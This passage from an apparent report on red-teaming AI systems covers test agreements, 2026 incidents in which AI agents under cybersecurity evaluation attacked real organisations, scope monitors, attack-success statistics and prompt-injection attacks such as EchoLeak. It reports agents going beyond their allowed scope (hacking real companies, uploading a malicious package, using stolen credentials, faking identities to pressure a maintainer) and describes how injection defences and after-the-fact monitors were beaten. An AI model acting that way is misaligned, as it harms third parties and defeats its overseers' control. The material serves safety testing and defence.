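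The test is of little use for assessing harms that don't depend on an attacker's gain. A person in distress who gets bad advice isn't planning an attack that they could carry out by other means. An abusive reply sent in the company's name can hurt a customer even if similar abuse is easy to find online. For the lock-opening answer, the company might reasonably record some embarrassment as the impact, but not burglary.

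### The rules and the duties on each side

Rules of engagement are an agreement, based on the threat model, about how the test will be run. For the support assistant, they might let testers send email from test accounts and try to retrieve the records of invented customers. They might also forbid contact with real customers and require testers to stop and call a named person if real personal data appears. They should set dates for reporting findings, repairing flaws and publishing the results.

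The rules affect what testers can find. If they exclude outgoing mail, for instance, testers can't show whether the assistant sends one customer's details to another, and the report should include this limitation.

Sinha and colleagues divide the duties between the host (the organisation that owns the system) and the red team. The host defines the scope, the desired outcomes, the attacker profiles and their priority. It also states what it needs to make repairs, such as a written report or a demonstration. The red team uses its experience to help set the rules, then puts the host's goals first and keeps to the agreed threat models.

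The host also gives reasonable legal protection to testers who act in good faith, and in return the testers stay within the agreed bounds. The host sets a disclosure policy that permits publication after a grace period, and the red team reports flaws under that policy. The agreement specifies who is responsible for coordinated disclosure to other affected parties. If the host is responsible, it keeps the red team informed of progress, and the red team considers following up if it hears nothing.

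After the test, the red team has to demonstrate each flaw and argue fairly for how serious the risk is, and the host has to work with the team on repairs. These duties give the red team some protection from managers who don't want to hear bad news, though a host that won't work on repairs can still waste the exercise.

### What AI adds to the agreement

A model can change during a test. If the company rents its model from a provider, the provider may replace the version behind the same product name, and an attack that worked on Monday may fail on Thursday for reasons unrelated to the company's repairs. The agreement should therefore *pin* the model version, or fix one exact version for the test, where the provider allows it. Testers should also record the standing instructions, the settings and the tools. Even then, the same input can produce different answers, so a single attempt is weak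 evidence of whether an attack works.

The company that owns the support assistant can authorise an attack on its own software, but it can't waive the model provider's terms of use. Sinha and colleagues note that leading model providers' policies often don't protect good-faith security research. Testers who send hundreds of jailbreak attempts could lose their account halfway through the exercise or face a legal complaint. The host should get the provider's written permission before the test begins.

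Some tests can harm the testers. People who try to elicit violent or abusive material may have to read or watch it for hours, much as content moderators do. Sinha and colleagues recommend limiting this exposure and offering recovery services. A team could limit exposure by having software sort the outputs first, blurring images and rotating staff. The agreement should give someone the budget for these protections.

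Testing for non-security harms also requires experts from outside security. Sinha and colleagues suggest consulting specialists in psychological and social harm, and chemists or virologists when a test concerns help with weapons. The host should find these experts early, because they may change the test's goals as well as judge its results. For example, a chemist could explain that the difficult part of a process is one the testers hadn't thought to ask about.

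Members of the public can help test for harms that depend on daily life. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 exercise run with NIST. It was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 participants. They were given specific scenarios, such as getting a meal planner to give harmful food advice. A related exercise in Singapore looked at bias across nine countries and languages.

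Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom worked for the nonprofit that ran the exercises, argue that a developer's own list of harms can leave out categories that users would name, and that general lists don't fit particular settings well. Their short paper shows that broad recruitment is possible but gives no figures to show that the public found harms a specialist team would have missed.

### The 2026 incidents

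A written scope works fairly well for human testers, who can ask about unclear rules and face consequences for breaking them. It works less well for an AI agent, a model that takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. In 2026, several agents attacked real organisations while developers and outside testers were measuring the agents' hacking ability.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that Anthropic's Claude models had broken into real systems in six of those runs, affecting three organisations.

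The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts said that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The three incidents went as follows:

- The fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
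- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, where it remained for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

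The attacks mostly relied on basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed the intrusion. Six in 141,006 does not measure how often agents with an open connection misbehave, since many of the runs may not have had one.

Anthropic first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, whose written reasoning had described the targets as simulated. In a later assessment, it said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from that reasoning alone. It had also found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar severity.

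The later assessment describes two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a tendency to pursue the task even when this could cause harm. To study these faults, Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often after Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 mostly carried on until it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

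None of the original prompts stated which systems were in scope, so clearer wording might have prevented some of the harm. But Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that did state the scope, and whose only solution lay outside it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the figures may not predict their behaviour on real systems. The rates are still too high for anyone to rely on a written boundary alone.

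All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises built by one outside partner, Irregular. Irregular's clients include leading AI developers, and its *Addressing Recent Incidents* says it assesses future models for security risks before release. Reuters (2026) reported on August 6 that Meta had confirmed a similar case, in which an error by Irregular gave a Meta model internet access and the model hacked another company. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing an unnamed source, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the hacked company's internal systems.

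An Irregular spokesperson told the BBC that the Meta case involved exactly the same problem as Anthropic's, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'*. OpenAI also had a case with Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face attack. Willison (2026) quotes its explanation that a fictional target's name matched a real web domain, and that the model exploited the real site. Irregular stressed that none of this was a "sandbox escape", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). That distinction is fair, since these models used a connection that people had left open. But a single supplier's configuration error affected three developers, each of which could have checked the connection itself.

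The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under realistic conditions. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran one exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, it found 19 actions outside the permitted scope.

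Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine runs out of 43, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the actions also belonged to one sustained effort, so the proportion is a poor guide to what would happen elsewhere.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. General security monitoring detected the behaviour on July 28, three days after it began, and staff contained the incident within about an hour.

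UK AISI gives several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agents not to target real people, and no monitor was watching the exercise as it ran. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved, so its threat model was out of date.

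Many threat models also omit the agent under test, which did the damage in these incidents while pursuing a task its testers had set. The actor Microsoft describes is a person, hostile or innocent, whom the testers imitate. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues wrote that systems acting against their developers' intentions appeared to pose very little risk, though they suggested a parallel with insider threats, meaning staff who misuse their access. Given the incidents of summer 2026, anyone testing a capable agent should probably list it as a possible source of harm.

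### Enforcing the scope

Anthropic and UK AISI both responded with technical controls. UK AISI is adding finer network restrictions to its exercises and will require staff to justify internet access each time. It is also introducing checks that each task can be solved within the rules, and monitors that can block an action during a run.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar changes. The company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and built a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, to detect attempts to leave a test environment. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic resumed outside tests after asking its partners to adopt these practices:

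- By default, the test environment has no internet access, and its only outside connection is to the model. Partners check this before every evaluation.
- Under close human supervision, the model first tries to escape from the environment, so that testers can find any gaps.
- Testers confirm that the task has a solution.
- The prompt lists the permitted targets and actions, and states limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains a valid instruction if someone misconfigures the network, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
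- A monitor that knows the scope watches the run and ends it if the model goes outside.

Monitors can also fail. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the company's tests. Closing the network connection has the advantage of not depending on a monitor's judgement.

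For the support assistant, the testers could work on a separate copy filled with invented customers. The copy's mail server would deliver only to the testers' own addresses, and its passwords would work nowhere else. If an attack made the assistant email every customer, only the testers would receive the messages. But the testers can't learn from a sealed copy whether the real spam filter would have stopped the attack, or whether support staff would have noticed it. Human testers can check this on the live system, using a few harmless messages and test accounts that the host has approved.

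## Testing a system that answers differently each time

A penetration tester needs to extract records from an unpatched MOVEit server only once to prove that it has a flaw. Anyone who sends the same input to the same version of the program should get the same result, and an engineer can identify the code at fault. Some conventional exploits work less reliably, for instance because they depend on timing, but one success is still enough to prove the flaw exists.

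One harmful answer from a language model shows that the model can fail, but not how often. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. A setting called *temperature* controls how often it picks an unlikely fragment. The support assistant might therefore disclose a stranger's address once, then refuse the next fifty times it receives the same email. A tester who sees only the disclosure can't tell whether the assistant fails once in two emails or once in 100,000.

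Sometimes a tester needs only one example, such as a single disclosed address, to justify checking what the account-lookup tool returns. But researchers and companies also report an *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts that achieve a stated goal under stated test conditions. They use it to claim that one model is safer than another, or that a repair worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the evidence often doesn't support such claims, though they don't object to red teaming that only collects examples.

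### Running the trials

Suppose the testers want to know how often a fraudster's email gets the support assistant to disclose another customer's address. They first hold the model version, standing instructions and settings constant, because a single setting can change the result a great deal. In a Cisco study of 15 commercial models, attacks spread over several turns of conversation succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast 88.3% of the time, but 43.5% with its reasoning mode on, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*.

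The testers then define success before they see any results. They have to decide, for example, whether half an address or an invented one counts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with a fairly strict definition. In most of its scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the AI agent had taken the harmful action, such as using a tool in a particular way. A language model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10, partly on whether it hid the attack from the user, and every score had to be above 7. The organisers chose that threshold from experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data, so the second check was less exact than the first.

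Each trial should start from a fresh conversation and a restored copy of the data. Otherwise one trial can affect the next, as in UK AISI's exercise, where later agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The testers also need variety and repetition. They learn only about one email if they send it 200 times, but if they send 200 different emails once each, they learn the average success rate without being able to tell whether a few emails account for all the successes. Forty emails sent five times each would be a reasonable compromise.

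If 6 of the 200 trials succeed, the measured rate is 3%, but chance alone could easily have produced 3 successes or 10. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 1.4% to 6.4%, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. This interval is too narrow if several successes came from the same email, because repeats of one email tend to give similar results. In that case, the testers should calculate the interval from the variation between emails.

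They should also log every input, output, tool call, setting and grade. Chouldechova and colleagues wanted to reanalyse earlier jailbreak experiments but found the logged data insufficient, so they had to run their own. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, add that a success rate describes one session and may differ in the next, which is a reason to repeat the whole run as well as the individual trials.

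### Checking the grader

Nobody can read 100,000 replies, so a program or another language model usually decides which attacks succeeded. Such a grader misses some real successes and counts some harmless replies as successes. Let α be the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of real successes that the grader catches, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of failures that it wrongly counts. The measured rate will then be, on average:

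measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The grader judges about 80% of each system's replies correctly, yet on average it reports a success rate of 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This happens if the grader recognizes 76% of successful attacks on the first system and wrongly counts 16% of failed attacks as successes, but recognizes 90% and wrongly counts 30% on the second. The second system looks less safe only because the grader's error rates differ between the two.

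Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two graders often misclassified a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely did so with other models. Deliberately strange attack text may cause similar errors, because it can make a model produce nonsense that a grader misclassifies as compliance.

False alarms distort the measured success rate most when real successes are rare. If the true rate is 1% and the grader catches 90% of successes but wrongly counts 3% of failures as successes, the measured rate will be about 3.9%. More than three-quarters of the recorded successes will be false.

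To find the error rates, the testers can have people label a random sample of replies without seeing the grader's verdicts. The sample has to include replies that the grader passed as harmless, or nobody will learn what it missed. With both error rates known, the testers can turn the equation round:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this brings 3.9% back to about 1%. Testers need a separate sample for each model and each kind of attack they want to compare. If the people labelling the replies often disagree, the definition of success probably needs more work.

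Even a perfect grader can't make up for badly chosen prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues. Models in that study had answered 31% to 52% of the prompts without any jailbreak. Some of the prompts were harmless questions, such as how the subscriptions of adult websites work. Of the ten prompts about political activities, there was only one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Chu and colleagues had reported their highest success rates against two OpenAI models in that category.

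### What repeated attempts add up to

An attacker who fails can often try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 attempts give 95%. A 1% rate is therefore not very reassuring when a fraudster can send thousands of emails. It is more reassuring if the company locks out a sender after the first suspicious message. Testers should report the single-attempt rate with an estimate of how many attempts an attacker would get, which depends on the product's monitoring and limits and hardly at all on the model.

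The same reasoning applies to a test in which nothing went wrong. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%, but not that it is zero. The exact calculation requires 299 clean trials for a 1% bound, a figure that Kaur (2026) also derives in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, crediting the general result to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

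According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of zero for Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 test scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, and the 129 are a fair sample of the situations such an agent encounters, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of breakable scenarios is 2.3%, so this good result is still compatible with one scenario in fifty being breakable.

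Kaur, who works at a security vendor's research lab, asks how much a clean test, one that finds no harm, should change someone's mind. If a model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 138 clean trials halve the odds that it is 1%, and 458 cut them to a tenth of their starting value. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean trials leave the odds of the higher rate at 77% of their starting value. When the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower is half that, even 100,000 clean trials can't halve the odds.

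A benchmark that finds no failures can therefore be quite strong evidence against common failures but almost worthless as evidence against rare, catastrophic ones. Kaur's calculation also assumes that the trials are roughly independent. If a model behaves better because it recognises that it is being tested, the results share a common cause, and testers may learn little more from a thousand trials than from one.

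### Where the formula goes wrong

Testers usually know only the average success rate across prompts. Using that average as p in the formula can overstate the chance that repeating one randomly chosen prompt will succeed. Suppose that out of 100 attack prompts, 10 work 10% of the time and the other 90 never work. The average is 1%, so the formula gives a 63% chance of success in 100 attempts. But an attacker who picks one prompt at random and sends it 100 times has only about a 10% chance, because 90% of the prompts never work.

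An attacker who sends each of the 100 prompts once has about a 65% chance of success, slightly higher than the formula gives. An attacker who finds the ten prompts that can work and uses only those for all 100 attempts is almost certain to succeed. The average success rate across the 100 prompts is 1% in all three cases.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, found such differences in an experiment on *agent hijacking*, its name for indirect prompt injection against AI agents. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, tested an agent built on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich, provided the agent with simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tools. Each scenario paired a legitimate task with a malicious one contained in the injected text.

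CAISI chose five malicious tasks, ranging from sending an innocuous email to stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% for single attempts and 80% when each task was attempted 25 times. If every attempt at every task had a 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would have succeeded on practically all of them. Some tasks must have been much harder than others, so CAISI recommends reporting each task separately. Separate results also keep a harmless email from counting the same as a stolen file, a difference the severity rating should reflect.

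Anthropic's system cards, published with its models, report prompt-injection results by number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Opus 4.5's figures from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The technology news site VentureBeat gives figures for Opus 4.6, whose card came out in February 2026, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the Opus 5 card. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula to the single-attempt rate.

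| Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hijacking tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 80% in 25 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 | 38%, 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface, no safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Schneier on Security) | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | about 7% |
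| Claude Opus 5 (Schneier on Security) | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | about 3% |

The formula's estimate is too high every time, and the gap grows with the number of attempts. Only the last two rows come from the same benchmark, so the table is not evidence of steady improvement over time.

On that shared benchmark, Opus 5 did much better than other developers' models. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best of the others, and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. These are Anthropic's own published figures, and a patient attacker could make far more than 15 attempts. A thousand attempts would do no better than 15 if only 2% of the scenarios are breakable, but would break most of them if all are slightly breakable. The results for 1 and 15 attempts aren't enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

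The same system cards show that resistance to attack depends heavily on where the model is working. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without any extra safeguards. When the model used a graphical interface, attackers got through within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time, even with the safeguards on. Opus 5.5, the newest of these models, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

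### Attackers who change their approach

Real attackers usually look at what failed and change it rather than send the same text a thousand times. An *adaptive* test imitates this by developing attacks against the particular defence, whereas a fixed test replays attacks written earlier, often against other models.

CAISI and UK AISI tried both on the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent. The strongest attack that came with AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. Their red teamers then developed new attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on the remaining tasks, so that the attacks couldn't succeed just by fitting the examples. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Even by the formula, an attacker would need about 14 attempts with the old attack to match that rate. The new attacks also worked in the travel, messaging and banking environments, though the red teamers hadn't designed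 them for those.

The broadest evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some of these defences add warnings to the model's instructions, some train the model on known attacks, some put a separate filter around the model, and some plant a hidden check that an injected instruction should disturb. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

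For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the kind of attack that seemed most likely to work. In one kind, a language model proposed attack texts and learned from their scores. In another, a program kept the most promising texts and had a language model vary them. The researchers also used gradient methods and held an online competition with over 500 human participants. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure the grader hadn't wrongly marked any as successful.

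The attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. A defence that marks which text to trust let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive search beat it more than 95% of the time. Switching from fixed to adaptive attacks raised the success rate against a model trained to resist injection from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, the most resistant filter, still failed 71% of the time. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks that a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent completed from 74% to 39%. Testers should measure useful work alongside attacks, because a defence can look safe by blocking nearly everything.

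A test in which every attack fails can bound the success rate only for attacks like the ones tested. With no defence added, GPT-5 Mini resisted AgentDojo's standard attack in every scenario, so the 3/n rule would have given a low upper bound on the attack's success rate. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of the same scenarios within 800 queries, and half of those successes took fewer than about 60 queries.

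Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous conditions. Some attacks received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a commercial product would probably not reveal, and the researchers deliberately put no tight limit on computing power. They wanted to know whether anyone could break the defences, not what resources it would take, so in this report's terms they measured theoretical risk. A defence that a determined expert can beat may still stop casual attackers, as the researchers say of filters. On GPT-5 Mini, the text-marking defence also reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%.

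*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues broke eight defences against indirect prompt injection, each more than half the time. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes adaptive testing of agents that browse the web as still limited in scope. It clearly specifies three attackers: one uses a fixed web page without knowing the defence, one refines the page over up to 10 rounds of feedback, and one reuses pages developed against a different agent. Any success rate against a defence should come with a similar description of the attacker.

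Strong attacks are also better evidence when they fail, for the reason Kaur gives. In an invented example, an attack campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. A single failure is then as strong evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark with a harm rate of one in a thousand. But if the campaign breaks 90% of safe and unsafe systems alike, its failure doesn't help testers tell which kind they have. They can't distinguish the two campaigns by attack success rate alone.

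### Competitions with thousands of attackers

A competition is another way to get attackers who adapt. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, with UK AISI among its sponsors and judges. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models, without knowing which model they faced. Across 44 scenarios with simulated tools, they tried to make the agents do things such as leak private data or take forbidden actions. They could use direct or indirect prompt injection. Automated graders judged the attacks first, and human experts settled appeals.

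The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 60,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly. Indirect injection succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. This is a concern for products that read strangers' messages, such as the support assistant.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them against 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. A single attempt produced violations in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, most models failed in nearly all scenarios. Every attack had already worked on at least one model, so these rates show what a well-prepared attacker could do and would greatly overstate the success of a typical attempt.

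The competition with two checks, run by Dziemian and colleagues, was a follow-up focused on indirect injection. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the whole conversation before they wrote their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Few real attackers would know as much, and the researchers describe their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks happen.

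Participants also chose their own targets, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the totals. A low attack success rate might partly reflect who attacked that model, although most models faced a similar number of people and the researchers found no clear link between that number and the success rate.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, about the same event, points out that attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. A company with a small budget could therefore start with attacks that have beaten robust models, if it can get them. If it used attacks that had only worked on weak models and they failed, that would be little evidence that its system is secure.

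### When two success rates are comparable

The 2026 competition had lower success rates than the 2025 one, but that doesn't show that agents became safer, because the models, scenarios, participants and definition of success had all changed. The rate also depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per submission. Participants could try attacks privately and submit only the ones that looked promising. Dziemian and colleagues counted 8,648 successes after removing duplicates, which is 3.2% of all 271,588 attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

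Chouldechova and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, set two conditions for comparing rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must validly measure its own quantity. They liken breaking the first condition to running a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, which would be unfair however many patients took part.

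The main example is an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for a well-known gradient attack. The gradient attack got one reply per request, while the new method got 392 (eight under each of 49 settings), from which a grader picked the most promising. If a request has just a 1% chance of working each time, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed 98% of the time. Because the two methods had such different numbers of attempts, the experiment could not show which was better.

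Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same model with a somewhat different grader. The best method reached 88%, and many of the others stayed below 60%. Anyone who claims that a new jailbreak works well over many attempts should first show that it beats simple repetition.

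Rates can differ just as much for the same model. On the benchmark in the table, single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time. In a coding environment, an automated adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts against the same model, or 2.09% with safeguards, according to VentureBeat. None of these figures is wrong, so a vendor could quote the most favorable one without being inaccurate.

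Even the ranking of two models can reverse when the test changes. In the Cisco study, Gemini 3 Pro failed 18.1% of the time against single messages and 73.3% against longer conversations, while Amazon's Nova Micro went from 64.9% to 30.9%. Comparing different products is harder still. Srivastava and colleagues note that a banking chatbot should be tested with attacks about banking, and that failure rates from unrelated prompts can mislead.

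The most useful comparison for the support assistant is probably between its results before and after a repair. The company can run the same attacks both times, with the same grader and number of attempts. It should then let the attackers adapt to the repaired version.

### People and automated attackers

In 29 of the scenarios that Nasr and colleagues tested, human participants and the automated search attacked the same defences. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison is uneven because it sets one run of the search against up to 500 people. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search had a higher success rate than the other two.

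*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found the opposite, with automated approaches succeeding 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. When people succeeded, they were typically about five times faster. Automation helped most with tasks that required methodical exploration, while people sometimes did better on tasks that required a creative idea.

The two results are compatible because programs and large groups of people have different strengths. A program can try hundreds of variations and record which ones worked, whereas most people get bored or run out of time. But a large group includes a few experts and many different ideas, so someone is likely to think of an approach that the program doesn't try. Nasr and colleagues' search rediscovered many known tricks, such as unusual encodings and fake system messages, but the researchers noticed no completely new strategy.

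People tend to write attacks that make sense to a reader, and *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that they often miss the unnatural strings that gradient methods find. It also cites evidence that the most capable language models already attacked about as well as experienced human testers. All these comparisons date from 2025, and automated attackers have probably improved since.

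An automated attacker also searches for whatever its grader rewards. If the company has defined success as disclosing an address, the program won't report that the assistant promised a customer a refund, even if this happens in half the runs. A person reading the replies might notice. The company could therefore have people explore the assistant first and write success criteria from what they find. A program could then repeat and vary the attacks thousands of times, while people check a sample of the grades and read some of the replies it marked as harmless.

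## Rating how much harm a finding could do

Suppose that 6 of 200 test emails get the support assistant to send the fraudster another customer's address. The testers rate the harm of each success separately, because the 3% success rate doesn't measure it. They follow the attack from the model's output to an action, then to the asset it affects, and finally to someone's loss.

### From an output to a loss

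In this attack, the output is a request to look up a stranger's account. The action is ordinary software performing the lookup and emailing the result. The asset is the customer's record, and the loss might be a hijacked account or the company's cost of notifying its customers. Tests on a copy of the system filled with invented customers can prove every step until the record leaves the system. The size of the loss remains an estimate, based on how many records the attack could reach and what a criminal could do with them.

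If the company removed the account lookup and outgoing mail, so the chatbot could only answer questions, the same injected instructions might still work 3% of the time. But the chatbot could only write text for the person who typed the instructions. That person might post a rude answer online, which would embarrass the company but wouldn't expose any customer's data.

Researchers at Aim Labs demonstrated the severe version in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and documents. In their attack, EchoLeak, an outsider sends an ordinary-looking email with a hidden prompt that tells Copilot to send sensitive data to the attacker, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*. The victim doesn't have to click on anything. Microsoft (2025) describes data theft as one of the most widely demonstrated effects of indirect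 prompt injection.

For the support assistant, the testers could write: "Anyone with an email account and a customer's account number can obtain that customer's address. This worked in 6 of 200 attempts on a copy of the system, and the lookup tool returns any account." This statement of theoretical risk gives the attacker's starting point, the result and the evidence.

### What CVSS measures

Security teams usually rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. An assessor answers a fixed set of questions, and a formula turns the answers into the score. In version 4.0, some questions cover how hard the flaw is to exploit, including whether an attacker can reach it over a network and whether the attack needs special conditions, an account or an action by a user. Others cover the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability,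 both in the vulnerable system and in other systems. Scores from 9.0 to 10.0 are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 Low.

Assessors can disagree even about a well-documented flaw. Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 under the older CVSS 3.1, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public record. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists a second rating of 7.5, so the flaw is Critical in one assessment and High in the other. The assessments differ on only two points. Microsoft judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component, which alone raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6. It also judged that an attacker could alter some data, which raises it to 9.3.

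The type of flaw doesn't determine the score either. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classes EchoLeak as command injection in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). It lists two other Copilot flaws in the same class, one with a score of 6.5 (*CVE-2025-53774*, 2025) and the other with 8.2 (*CVE-2025-53787*, 2025).

A vulnerability can have a high severity score even if nobody has exploited it. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and CISA's entry in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists exploitation as "none". CVSS 4.0 has an optional metric for whether exploits exist, but the base score doesn't include it. CVSS also often assumes the most severe exploitation, as *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) notes, so its scores are better used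 as a starting point for a risk assessment than as the final result.

### Where CVSS fits AI badly

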